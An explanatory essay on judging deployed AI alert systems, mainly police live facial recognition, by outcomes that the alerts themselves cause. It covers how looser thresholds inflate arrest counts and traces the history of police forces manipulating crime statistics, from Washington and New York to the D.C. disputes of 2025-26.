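# Evaluating deployed AI by outcomes the system itself causes

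## What does it mean for an AI system to cause the outcomes it is judged by?

Many of the AI systems that organisations use every day issue alerts. A camera system picks out a face resembling one on a police list, a network of microphones reports a possible gunshot, or hospital software flags a patient who may be developing sepsis, and somebody then decides whether to act. One way to judge such a system is by what came of its alerts, for instance by counting arrests. Each of those arrests happened, or came to official notice, because a person acted on an alert. A *self-caused outcome* is an event that counts as evidence of the system's success and entered the record because someone acted on the system's alert. When a system is scored on self-caused outcomes, issuing more alerts can raise its score even if it has become no better at finding what its owner bought it to find.

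Live facial recognition in British policing shows how an AI system can cause the outcomes it is judged by, because the police have published definitions for nearly every step. On 25 August 2025, at London's Notting Hill Carnival, police cameras picked out a 58-year-old man wanted by the courts since October 2015 for harassing a woman, and officers arrested him. The Metropolitan Police presented the arrest as one of the year's successes in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which announced the force's annual report on the technology.

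### From the camera to the annual report

The causal chain starts before anyone switches on a camera, when officers compile a watchlist of photographs for the software to compare with passing faces. The wanted man could set off an alert only because someone had put him on that list. The length of the list is also a choice. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), a public log of each use of the cameras, records watchlists of between 2,734 and 13,837 images.

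On the day, the software finds a face in the video, reduces it to a numerical template and compares that with the template of every photograph on the list. Each comparison produces a score of how alike the two faces are. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for police forces in England and Wales, defines the *threshold* as the configurable point above which a score results in an alert. In the wider sense that also covers gunshot sensors and hospital software, an *alert* is any system output meant to prompt someone to act. The software issues an alert if s > t, where s is the score and t is the threshold. Somebody sets t, and it doesn't depend on the man's face. *Loosening* the threshold means lowering t, so that weaker resemblances also produce alerts.

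The threshold affects both the number of false alerts and the *detection rate*, the share of real targets for which the system issues an alert (the police term is "true recognition rate"). For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested one commercial product on footage of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras. Lowering the threshold from 63 to 45 raised the detection rate from 83% to 94% of the volunteers' passes, and false alerts rose from none to 48. At a fixed threshold of 55, the detection rate still varied, from 84% on Oxford Street one day in July to 93% at Piccadilly Circus three weeks later. The laboratory also expects false alerts to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist.

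After the alert, an officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person, a step the police call adjudication. Immigration Enforcement (2025), the Home Office body that planned a trial of the same technology at a UK port, splits this work between a trained operator, who judges the match and decides whether to send officers, and the officers, who make further checks and decide what to do. Any of these decisions can affect whether an alert reaches the statistics, and so can the number of officers on duty and what they look for once they have stopped someone.

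On 12 December 2025 the cameras in Manchester city centre produced 15 alerts. Staff recorded all 15 as true matches, and stops confirmed 13 of them. One stop ended in an arrest and 12 in some other outcome. The *hit rate* is the share of alerts followed by the outcome that counts as success. For this deployment it could be 7%, 87% or 100%, depending on whether success means an arrest, any recorded outcome or a match that staff recorded as true. An annual report has to choose one of these figures. The more depends on the figure, the greater the pressure to choose a flattering one, a tendency that social scientists call Campbell's law. The Met's headline figure was 962 arrests, including that of the man from the Carnival.

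### How an alert produces its own evidence

An alert can cause the event that is counted. Suppose officers stop a man because of a mistaken match, he objects, the exchange becomes heated, and they arrest him for obstruction. The tally gains an arrest for an offence that would not have happened without the alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* describes the nearest documented case. In April 2025, officers at a facial recognition operation in Stratford, east London, stopped a man in connection with a violent watch robbery, and he produced a false passport. He showed the passport because he was stopped, but the arrest did not depend on it. The robbery came before the operation, and older custody photographs established who he was.

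Other alerts reveal something that was already true but would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Drugs found in a search are the standard example, since the person already had them but they would not have entered the statistics without the search. The Metropolitan Police describe another case, from Lewisham, south London, in July 2025. A court order barred a registered sex offender from using software to hide his browsing history, and police had put him on the watchlist so that officers could check whether he was complying. After an alert, they found that he was using a private browsing application, and he was jailed for 20 months.

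The breach was real, and the alert did not create it. It is less clear what the breach shows about facial recognition. The software matched a face and had no information about anyone's browsing. Officers might have found the same application by visiting the man at home. At the 2025 Carnival, the force stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. That result needs to be compared with the *background yield*, which is how often the same action produces the outcome when its subjects are chosen at random. Here, that would mean checking randomly chosen registered offenders. If one in ten of them were also in breach, then the cameras helped officers find people to check but did not help them pick out the ones who were breaking the rules. Drug searches raise the same difficulty, because anyone who searches enough strangers will find some drugs.

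An alert can also influence the judgement of whether it was correct. Under the College of Policing definitions, an alert is true when staff determine that the two images show the same person, and it becomes "confirmed" only after officers have engaged with that person. Before an operator makes the first determination, the software has searched thousands of photographs for a close likeness and put the pair on the screen, so the operator would often see a resemblance even if the match were wrong.

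An alert can be in one of three states, which the police labels only partly distinguish. A *confirmed* alert has evidence behind it, such as an identity check at the stop. An *unfounded* alert has been shown by evidence to be wrong. An *unconfirmed* alert has no evidence either way, however sure the operator felt. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, reports that its observers in London saw people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that police sometimes recorded these as true matches without further verification. Greater Manchester Police's log has separate columns for unconfirmed true and unconfirmed false alerts, which total 17 and zero between October 2025 and August 2026. The operators may well have been right all 17 times, since the log shows only two confirmed mistakes in the whole period, but they formed their opinions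 after the software had shown them a likeness.

### Outcomes fixed before the alert and outcomes created after it

The Carnival arrest is a self-caused outcome by the definition above, but it is still good evidence. The courts had wanted the man for almost ten years, and a sceptic could check the court's record and his identity without knowing that a camera was involved. Loosening the threshold can lead officers to more people on the courts' list without adding anyone to it. The imagined obstruction arrest differs because the offence did not exist before the alert, and nobody can verify it without going back to the stop that the alert set off. The browsing case falls between the two. The breach already existed, but only someone who checked could see it, so the number of recorded breaches will rise with the number of people officers check.

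The distinction matters because arrest totals mix these types. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of the 962 arrests were of people wanted by the courts.

A warrant settles whether the alert was right. It does not settle whether the alert made any difference, which depends on the *counterfactual*: what would have happened had the system not issued it. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, offer a notation that makes the problem easier to see. They treat a deployed system as a chain in which a score becomes a label, the label informs a decision, and the decision affects an outcome. Their notation attaches outcomes to decisions, but it adapts easily to alerts. Write Y(1) for what the record will show if officers see the alert and Y(0) for what it will show if they do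 not, with 1 for an arrest and 0 for none. The alert's effect is then

Y(1) − Y(0),

and for any single alert an evaluator can observe only one of the two terms.

For the man at the Carnival, Y(1) was 1. Y(0) was probably 0, even over a period much longer than that day, since ten years of ordinary policing had failed to find him. For someone whose warrant is a week old and whose address the police know, Y(0) over the following month could easily be 1, and the alert would have achieved little beyond an earlier arrest. In the obstruction case, there would certainly have been no such arrest without the alert, so Y(0) is 0 and the effect is 1, the largest value possible, even though this arrest is worth the least as evidence. Estimating a system's causal effect is therefore not enough if its alerts can create the outcome being measured. The evaluator also has to choose an outcome that somebody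 had reason to want before there was an alert.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the procedure an organisation would follow if it had no predictive system. For police looking for wanted people, that presumably means working through outstanding warrants by hand in the hours that officers now spend beside the cameras. One way to observe this directly is a *withheld alert*, which the system records but, by random choice, does not show to the people who would act on it. The paper's framework allows for this design because it includes a variable for whether the decision-maker sees the score in a given case. If the Met had withheld the Carnival alert, the date of the man's eventual arrest would have shown how long the police took to catch him without it, but a wanted man would have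 walked on through the crowd.

### Answers that exist before the system runs

A benchmark, the usual way of testing AI software before release, avoids most of this because its makers fix the answers in advance and the system's output cannot change them. The National Physical Laboratory evaluation did something similar on the street with a *seeded test*, which plants cases whose true answers the evaluator already knows. Volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets joined the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. Each wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned for each of ten walks past the cameras. The laboratory therefore knew who had passed and when, whether or not the software issued an alert.

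Loosening the threshold still raises the detection rate in such a test, but the results also show the extra false alerts, which a count of arrests alone leaves out. Immigration Enforcement warns users and vendors that concentrating on the detection rate alone "can significantly increase unmanageable false alerts".

The certainty comes with some loss of realism. The laboratory matched the volunteers against good photographs taken the same day, while a police photograph may be years old. It also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. The sample did not include people who take care to avoid cameras. Even a high detection rate cannot show whether finding people did anyone any good.

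Researchers can study more interesting questions with records from real deployments, but these records don't include correct answers to check against. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such records depend on choices about which events to log, how to define them and how to handle missing information. Their main example is California's reports on self-driving cars, which recorded how often the automated system disengaged during testing. Companies chose their own routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate could reflect easy roads as much as a good system.

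They also stress the denominator, which matters here because the official police false alert rate divides false alerts by the number of people who walk past the camera. In the College of Policing's worked example, one false alert per 1,000 passers-by gives a rate of 0.1%. If that were the only alert of the day, every alert would be wrong and the rate would still be 0.1%.

Facial recognition is harder to evaluate than a self-driving car in one respect, because an arrest counts in favour of the system whose alert led to it. A crash counts against the company whose car was involved, so the company has a strong incentive to reduce crashes.

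Better records would help, but only if someone decides early on to keep them. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in a randomised rollout and logged each time a doctor overruled it. The other let doctors use it as they liked and kept only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can work out what the model contributed, and the second cannot recover the missing evidence afterwards.

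Police forces face the same problem with *marginal yield*, the hit rate among only the alerts added by a looser threshold. If lowering the threshold raises a day's alerts from ten to sixteen, and one of the extra six leads to the arrest of a wanted person, the marginal yield is one in six, however good the first ten were. Calculating it requires the score behind each alert, or at least the threshold in force that day, and the Greater Manchester register has no column for either.

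## How far can a looser threshold raise the count of successes?

Every alert, even one on the wrong person, has some chance of leading to a recorded success. Officers who stop a man because of a mistaken match may find drugs on him, or learn that he is wanted by a court for something else. If the system issues enough mistaken alerts, arrests like these can outnumber the ones the police bought it to produce. A short formula shows when that happens.

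### The formula

Suppose that N people walk past a camera and that T of them are targets, the people the police hope to find. At a given threshold, the system alerts on D of the targets and on F other people. Let a be the share of alerts on targets that end in a success, and b the share of alerts on everyone else that do. The expected count is then

successes = a × D + b × F.

The value of a is below 1 because operators dismiss some correct matches, some people disappear into the crowd, and officers sometimes decide against an arrest. The value of b is in effect the background yield, which is very low where targets are rare because random stops would include hardly any of them.

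Lowering the threshold never removes an alert, because a face that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. D and F can therefore only grow. As long as a and b are both above zero, every added alert raises the expected count, whoever it falls on. The count stops rising only when the system alerts on everybody:

ceiling = a × T + b × (N − T).

At that point officers are stopping everyone who walks by, so the software contributes nothing. A perfect system, which alerts on every target and nobody else, would score only a × T, which is b × (N − T) lower. The difference is largest when targets are rare and crowds are large, as is usual for a police camera on a shopping street.

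The formula treats a and b as fixed while the threshold changes. For face recognition, this seems reasonable for b, because a stranger who looks a lot like a wanted man is no more likely to be carrying drugs than one who looks only a little like him. It would be less reasonable for software that scores suspicious behaviour, because people with higher scores might be more likely to be hiding something else.

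### An invented example

In this invented example, 100,000 people pass a camera in one day, and 50 of them are wanted. An alert on a wanted person leads to an arrest 80% of the time (a = 0.8), and an alert on anyone else leads to one 3% of the time (b = 0.03). The police can choose among three thresholds. The last row gives the ceiling.

| Setting | Wanted people alerted on | Others alerted on | Arrests | Hit rate | Detection rate |
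|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 38 | 2 | 30 | 76% | 76% |
| Middle | 45 | 200 | 42 | 17% | 90% |
| Loose | 49 | 5,000 | 189 | 4% | 98% |
| Everyone stopped | 50 | 99,950 | 3,039 | 3% | 100% |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one increases arrests sixfold but the number of wanted people found by only 29%. Of the 189 arrests at the loose setting, only about 39 are of wanted people, and the other 150 follow mistaken alerts. A perfect system would make 50 alerts and produce 40 arrests. The loose setting produces almost five times as many arrests, even though 99 out of 100 of its alerts pick the wrong person, so a buyer who compared the two on arrests alone would choose the worse system.

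The strict setting is fairly realistic. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the Metropolitan Police's log of its facial recognition operations, lists four deployments between 6 and 8 January 2026, at Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith. The cameras scanned an estimated 61,000 faces, which led to 33 alerts and 15 arrests. That is about five alerts and two or three arrests per 10,000 faces, compared with four and three in the example, and none of the four deployments resembles the loose setting. Staff recorded no false alerts. If all 33 matches were correct, a was about 0.45, well below the 0.8 assumed in the example, partly because officers took no action after 14 of the alerts.

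### What the added alerts contribute

The hit rate at the loose setting averages good alerts with bad ones. To judge the decision to loosen, an evaluator needs the marginal yield. If q is the share of targets among the added alerts, the formula gives

marginal yield = b + (a − b) × q.

If the added alerts include no targets, their yield is exactly b, the same as stopping people at random. In the example, moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 4,804 alerts and about 147 arrests, a marginal yield of 3.1% against a background yield of 3%. Only one in 1,200 of these alerts falls on a wanted person, so an officer who receives one learns almost nothing about the person flagged.

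The loose setting still sorts faces better than chance. The middle setting misses five wanted people in the crowd, and the loose setting finds four of them by alerting on about one in twenty of the remaining people. Picking the same number of people at random would probably find none. Finding those four might justify 4,800 mistaken alerts if they were planning a bombing, but surely not if they had missed a court date over unpaid fines. The arrest count doesn't help with this judgment, because 144 of the 147 added arrests are of other people.

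Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one looks much better than loosening it a step further. It adds 205 alerts and between 11 and 12 arrests, a marginal yield of 5.6%, and produces 28 mistaken alerts for each extra wanted person, compared with 1,200 for the next step.

Stop and search allows the same calculation with real numbers if we treat an officer's suspicion as a score and the decision to search as a threshold. In the year to March 2018, police in England and Wales carried out about 282,000 searches, the lowest total since the current series began in 2002, according to *Stop search and arrests at record lows* (Root, 2018). The Home Office's official statistical bulletin, *Police powers and procedures* (2025), puts that year's arrest rate at 17.1%, or about 48,300 arrests. The following year there were 383,629 searches and 58,876 arrests, according to the news site The London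 Economic. So about 101,000 extra searches came with about 10,600 extra arrests, a marginal yield of roughly 10%.

The overall arrest rate fell by only about two percentage points between those years, so the average overstated how productive the extra searches were. The comparison is rough because it also reflects any change in where officers searched and what they searched for. Still, 10% is well above the rate for searches without suspicion, so most of the added searches probably rested on some real information.

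Searches can increase without lowering the yield. In August 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that 36% of July's searches had found weapons, drugs or other evidence of offending, the highest rate in the force's history, although officers had carried out almost 20% more searches over the past year. The force acknowledged that higher volumes have often gone with lower detection rates. StopWatch's *A critique of new 'highs' in Met stop-search figures* (2026) objected that the force had not published the full data and that the record covered a single month. StopWatch campaigns for fairer policing, so it isn't neutral, but the objection is fair. Even if the figure holds up, it is compatible with the formula. The yield falls when officers search people they would previously have let pass, but it need not fall when more officers apply the same standard or when the standard improves.

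### How large is the background yield?

How much a looser threshold can inflate the count of successes depends mostly on b. The nearest official figures come from stop and search, where the stops are not random.

The Home Office counted 528,582 searches in England and Wales in the year ending March 2025, of which 14.9% led to an arrest. That rate is far too high an estimate of b, because nearly all the searches required reasonable grounds for suspicion. Searches under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 give a better estimate. Section 60 lets officers search people for weapons without individual suspicion, for a limited time and in a defined area where police expect violence. Officers made 202 arrests from 5,572 of these searches, or 3.6%.

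That figure probably overstates b for an ordinary street. Police use section 60 in places where they expect trouble, and officers still choose whom to search. A search also turns up more than an identity check does, and a facial recognition stop may involve only a look at someone's driving licence. But an officer who believes a computer has matched a man to a wanted list may look harder at him than at a passer-by, which would raise b.

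The section 60 arrest rate hardly changes with the number of searches, as a background yield ought to behave. StopWatch noted that section 60 searches halved in 2020/21, from 18,043 to 9,320, while the arrest rate stayed at 4%. In the year ending March 2024 there were 5,288 searches and the rate was 4.1%. If officers were working down from the most suspicious people to the least, halving the number of searches should have raised the arrest rate.

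There is very little evidence from facial recognition itself. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that in the year to September 2025, when the Metropolitan Police made its 962 arrests, the system falsely alerted on ten people. Officers arrested none of the ten, and did not stop four of them. The observed b is therefore zero, but it is based on six stops at most. Even if 15% of mistaken stops led to an arrest, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no arrests in six stops.

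Uncertainty about b barely changes the result for the strict setting in the invented example, which produces 30 or 31 arrests whether b is 1%, 3.6% or 15%. The loose setting produces 89, 219 or 789 arrests, respectively. Even a background yield of 1% more than doubles the loose setting's total from the 39 arrests of wanted people. An evaluator who knew b could subtract the accidental arrests from the total, but a force that has always used a strict threshold has had few chances to learn b.

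### Counts and rates

The count rises with every added alert. Reporting a rate instead can correct for this, depending on what the count is divided by.

Dividing the number of successes by the number of alerts gives the hit rate. In the example, it falls from 76% to 17% to 4% as the threshold loosens. Issuing more alerts at random cannot inflate the hit rate, but issuing fewer can raise it. If the police tightened the threshold until the system alerted on ten wanted people and nobody else, the hit rate would be 80%, the highest the example allows, but 40 wanted people would walk past without an alert.

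Dividing arrests by hours of operation does not correct for a looser threshold, because the number of hours does not grow when the system issues more alerts. A six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests. In UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*, the Metropolitan Police gives this as one arrest every 35 minutes of operation, which sounds like a measure of efficiency. In the invented example, arrests per hour would rise sixfold from the strict setting to the loose one, exactly as the total does.

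The false alert rate depends just as much on the denominator. At the middle setting, the official police rate is 0.2% of passers-by, which sounds close to perfect. But those 200 false alerts make up 82% of all alerts, so an officer acting on an alert would usually be approaching the wrong person. The gap was wider in a real deployment. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. The false alert rate was therefore about 0.0003% by the official method, but 100% as a share of alerts.

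The share of alerts that are false is more useful to the person on the street, but it too improves when the threshold is stricter. South East Londoner, a local news site, reports from the Metropolitan Police's deployment records that this share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Better software, a stricter threshold, or both could explain the fall. To tell which, we would need to know how the detection rate changed over the same years.

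Engineers usually deal with this by plotting two rates together. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*, by Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia, describes two standard methods for choosing a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the share of non-targets who trigger an alert. The middle setting looks excellent on this curve because it detects 90% of targets and triggers alerts on 0.2% of non-targets. A precision–recall curve plots the detection rate against the share of alerts that fall on real targets, which is 18% at the middle setting. Neither curve uses arrests, so the background yield cannot inflate them. But drawing either curve requires knowing who in the crowd was a target, including those the system missed, and nobody knows that on an ordinary street.

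### What limits the inflation

No police force is going to stop 5,000 people a day because of one camera, mainly for lack of staff time. If each stop takes one officer ten minutes, the strict setting in the example needs about seven hours of work and the loose setting about 840, not counting the time to process arrests.

When there are too few officers, loosening the threshold can lower the count. Suppose officers can make 100 stops a day and, when there are more alerts than that, respond to whichever ones they are free for. They still make 30 arrests at the strict setting, but only 17 at the middle setting and 4 at the loose one, because false alerts take up time they needed for correct ones. They could avoid this loss by acting on the highest scores first, but on the street alerts arrive one at a time, and the person flagged would be gone before officers could see whether a better match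 turned up.

This fits a more general result in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), which uses a simple mathematical model of software that directs intelligence analysts to the material most worth reading. In the model, the software's effectiveness depends on how people use it as well as on its own properties. They argue that a key consideration is how much an organisation spends on the mission apart from building the system. A police force, for example, can raise arrests by doubling the number of officers beside the cameras, without changing the software. The staffing limit is also weaker where responding to an alert takes little staff time.

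Operators can also limit the number of arrests by checking each match before sending officers. If operators in the example dismissed nine out of ten mistaken alerts, b would fall to 0.3% and the loose setting would produce 54 arrests instead of 189. But they would have to reject 4,500 mistaken alerts a day, and probably no one could stay attentive for that long.

The law also limits how far a looser threshold can inflate the count of successes, though less reliably. Under the main stop-and-search power in England and Wales, an officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect a person before searching them, which ought to rule out searches on weak alerts. But The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, reported that inspectors read 8,574 search records in about 2017, almost 200 from each force, and found that 504 of them, or 6%, lacked reasonable grounds.

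A harder problem is that a rule requiring suspicion does little to restrain a system when officers cite its alerts as the suspicion. Lungu and Johnson describe the case of Taki Allen, a 17-year-old in Baltimore County, Maryland. In October 2025, surveillance camera software misidentified the bag of crisps in his pocket as a gun, and police drew their weapons, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the crisps. If they had found drugs, an arrest count would have included him.

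Some arrests that follow mistaken alerts are wrongful, but a simple tally of arrests would still count them as successes. Angela Lipps of Tennessee, for example, spent five months in jail because facial recognition software had wrongly linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

### Other settings that act like a threshold

A legal or technical minimum for the threshold would not stop the police from raising the count of successes in other ways. The force's published log of the January deployments is useful, but it shows the same minimum threshold, 0.64, at all four sites. Nobody can therefore use it to work out how many more successes a looser threshold would produce, and the remaining differences in the count between sites must have come from something else.

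The length of the watchlist is the most powerful of these other settings. False alerts grow roughly in proportion to it, as the National Physical Laboratory expects, and so does the number of targets in the crowd if the added people are as likely to walk past as the original ones. Doubling the list in the invented example would put 100 wanted people in the crowd. The middle setting would alert on 90 of them and on about 400 others, and arrests would double from 42 to 84. The hit rate would stay at 17% and the detection rate at 90%, whereas loosening the threshold would change the hit rate. The effect of the longer list would show up only in who was arrested, for instance if a force had already listed all its suspected robbers and started adding people with unpaid fines. The four London watchlists each held about 16,840 images, more than the largest that Greater Manchester Police recorded.

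Location also affects the number of arrests. At Ilford the cameras scanned about 18,300 faces and officers made seven arrests, while at Hammersmith they scanned about 21,000 and officers made three. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance. The difference is much larger at the railway stations, where the transport police had one alert from a crowd of 330,000. At the average rate of the four January sites, that crowd would have set off nearly 180. The transport police's watchlist and threshold may have been different, but commuters may also include fewer wanted people than shoppers in the places that the log classes as crime hotspots. A force that moved its cameras from stations to high streets would report more arrests with the same software. The move might be sensible, but the increase would not be evidence that the software had improved.

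Running the system for longer also raises the count. If the crowd stays the same, doubling the hours doubles the true alerts, the false alerts and the arrests.

Finally, both a and b depend on which outcomes someone decides to count. Stop and search figures show how much this choice can matter. For the year ending March 2025, the Home Office reports that 66.8% of searches ended in no further action, or 73.5% if one leaves out the kinds of outcome it began to record in 2021, such as verbal warnings. So either 33% or 27% of searches led to further action, and 15% led to an arrest. In 23.9% of searches, the outcome was linked to the reason for the search.

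The choice of definition matters most where suspicion is weakest. Of section 60 searches, whose purpose is to find weapons, 3.1% had an outcome linked to that purpose and another 6.6% had an outcome that was not. Counting both would triple the success rate, while a narrower definition would lower it. StopWatch reports that in the year ending March 2024, 4% of section 60 searches led to an arrest but only 1% led to an arrest for offensive weapons. The yield from searching people without suspicion therefore ranges from 1% to almost 10%, depending on the definition. In the invented example, with a held at 0.8, the change in definition alone would move the loose setting from 89 successes to more than 520.

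Police forces have similar choices when they report facial recognition results. Of the 173 arrests in Croydon, 37 were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, which a force could reasonably report separately from arrests for rape or kidnap. The Metropolitan Police had made more than 1,400 facial recognition arrests by late 2025, and more than 1,000 of them had led to a charge or caution. Counting only those would make the total up to 30% smaller. In gunshot detection, a contract can even define every alert as correct until someone disproves it.

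Counting only outcomes linked to the original reason for an alert would exclude many accidental successes, but this method depends on accurate records. The Home Office found that some police forces by default enter the reason for the search as the reason for the arrest.

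## How have police forces inflated their own statistics?

Managers judge police officers largely by records that the officers write themselves. This gives officers a reason to skew the records in their favor, and since the 1960s researchers and auditors in several countries have caught them doing it. A police force that has bought an alert system faces a similar temptation, because its own staff record what came of each alert.

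The American psychologist Donald Campbell drew on two of the police cases when he stated Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that relying on a number to make decisions creates pressure to produce a flattering figure and also tends to distort the work the number measures. Officers under pressure may record false figures, but they may also change how they work to produce better true ones. One of Campbell's examples was an anti-crime drive in Washington, D.C., whose main effect he thought was to corrupt the crime figures. The other was a trade in burglars' confessions that changed how severely courts punished the burglars.

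In a 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, Rodger Patrick, a retired chief inspector of West Midlands Police in England, used police slang to classify the ways forces inflate their statistics. *Cuffing* means hiding a reported crime, as a conjuror hides a card up his cuff, by not recording it or by recording it as something less serious. *Nodding* means persuading suspects to admit to other crimes in return for a favour. The name comes from suspects who nodded from a police car at the houses they had burgled. *Stitching* means claiming an offence as solved on evidence too weak for a court. *Skewing* means moving officers from other work to whatever the targets measure.

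Patrick's scheme needs two changes here. It needs a category for invented activity, such as recording tests that nobody took. It also needs to separate two kinds of cuffing, filing a crime under the wrong heading and not recording it at all, because an auditor can reread a misfiled report but not one that nobody wrote.

### Recording a crime as something less serious

As a presidential candidate in 1968, Richard Nixon proposed to make Washington a national laboratory for fighting crime, since the federal government had direct authority there. Success would be judged by the FBI's Crime Index, a total of seven kinds of offence that local police counted and reported. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) examined how officers could lower that total without preventing any crime. A theft counted towards the index only if the stolen goods were worth $50 or more. Police had to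 estimate the value of goods they could not see, and a theft they valued at $49 did not count.

Burglaries took more effort to hide. An officer could ignore the break-in, record a simple theft and undervalue the goods, or could decide that the intruder had only meant to vandalise the place. Robbery was the hardest to downgrade because the victim had been there and might object, but officers sometimes did it anyway. Seidman and Couzens cite a newspaper account of a 61-year-old man in Baltimore who was punched repeatedly in the face by a robber while getting out of a taxi. The officer interviewed the man, who was still wearing a bloodstained bandage, then reported him uninjured and labelled the case a simple larceny.

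Seidman and Couzens concluded that at least part of Washington's reported fall in crime came from downgrading larcenies and, to a lesser extent, burglaries. They attributed the downgrading to political pressure on the people who recorded crime. Larceny, burglary and robbery made up about 73% of the city's index offences in 1970, so small shifts in judgement could change the total.

In 1994 New York's police department introduced CompStat, a system of regular meetings at which chiefs questioned precinct commanders, in front of their colleagues, about the latest crime figures. A commander's career could depend on the answers. In 2008 the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers who had reached the rank of captain or above, and 491 replied. More than 100 said that the pressure to reduce crime every year had led some commanders and supervisors to manipulate the figures.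 Some described colleagues who searched eBay for lower prices for stolen goods, so that a theft could be valued at under $1,000 and recorded as petty larceny instead of grand larceny.

The survey strongly suggests that senior officers knew about the practice, but it cannot show how many reports they changed. It includes only those who chose to reply, some of whom may have had grievances, and several could have been describing the same few precincts.

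In 2011, after a Brooklyn officer secretly recorded his supervisors and accused them of suppressing crime reports, the police commissioner asked a panel of former federal prosecutors to review how the department recorded crime. The panel, the Crime Reporting Review Committee, reported in 2013 that the department's own auditors had found mistakes in only a small percentage of reports. But the mistakes tended to make crimes look less serious, and there were enough of them to appreciably affect some reported crime rates. If officers had simply been careless, their mistakes should have been split more evenly between overstating and understating how serious crimes were.

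New York's long fall in crime was still real. Franklin Zimring, a criminologist at Berkeley, compared the police figures with records the police did not control, including health department homicide counts and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found closely matching declines.

### Washington again, in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 politicians began arguing over Washington's crime figures again, this time over the daily crime report, a public tally of nine categories of serious offence. Officers kept a shooting that hit nobody out of the tally when they recorded it as endangerment with a firearm instead of assault with a dangerous weapon. Recording a burglary as an unlawful entry and a theft lowered the burglary count.

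*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a December report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to record crimes in less serious categories. Some of the eight current and former district commanders interviewed described briefings, two a week in person and three by video, at which Smith berated people whose crime figures had risen. One commander recalled being called to the front after a run of robberies and leaving feeling like the robber. Another described reporting a shooting as an assault with a dangerous weapon, then hearing from a superior that an executive assistant chief wanted it recorded as endangerment.

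Smith, who had already announced her resignation, denied ever authorising or supporting manipulation. Newsday (2025) also reported objections from the mayor, Muriel Bowser, who pointed out that the committee had not interviewed Smith or any assistant chief. By Bowser's count, two officials supplied 20 of the 22 long quotations criticising Smith's management.

Five days later the committee's Democratic staff quoted the same commanders to support the opposite conclusion. In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), one commander reports no experience of pressure to downgrade crimes. Another, one of Smith's main critics in the Republican version, says that hiding crimes would be foolish because the chief would then send officers elsewhere. The Republicans had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could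 not check how either side had chosen its quotations.

Both sides had something at stake. President Trump had taken control of the city's police in August 2025 because he said crime was out of control, while the official figures showed it falling. The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who read the crime reports themselves. The office of Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney Trump had appointed, reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Pirro said officers had misclassified a "significant number" of the reports, making crime look lower than it was, but her office brought no charges.

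A leaked draft of Pirro's findings, which the committee's Democrats cite, suggests that the effect on the most serious assaults was small. Investigators found ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon. They also found six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, but none of these belonged in that category.

In May, The Washington Times (2026) described a 554-page report by the police department's own investigators, who said that one captain had downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right", an offence that the daily report leaves out. The captain admitted mislabelling crimes and blamed extreme pressure at the briefings. A district commander had reclassified 157 offences and said he was correcting them. The investigators linked 19 officers to the misconduct but did not accuse Smith, who had not spoken to them,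 of ordering anyone to change the figures.

By late July, 11 of the 13 officers the department had put on leave were still on the force and two had left, according to the Associated Press report *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026).

Fields was writing about the city's inspector general, who had published a separate inspection that day. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) covers 2015 to 2025, so most of the problems it describes began before Smith became chief. Around 2013 the department closed and never replaced an independent unit that checked whether the heading on each crime report matched the officer's account. Authorised users of the records software could change the offence on an approved report without telling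 the officer who wrote it. The software logged each edit, but nobody was assigned to review the logs.

The inspector general made no finding of fraud or intent. This does little to clear the department, because the office set out to examine the controls and expressly ruled out judging whether specific reports were accurate. Staff did tell its inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends they expected or wanted.

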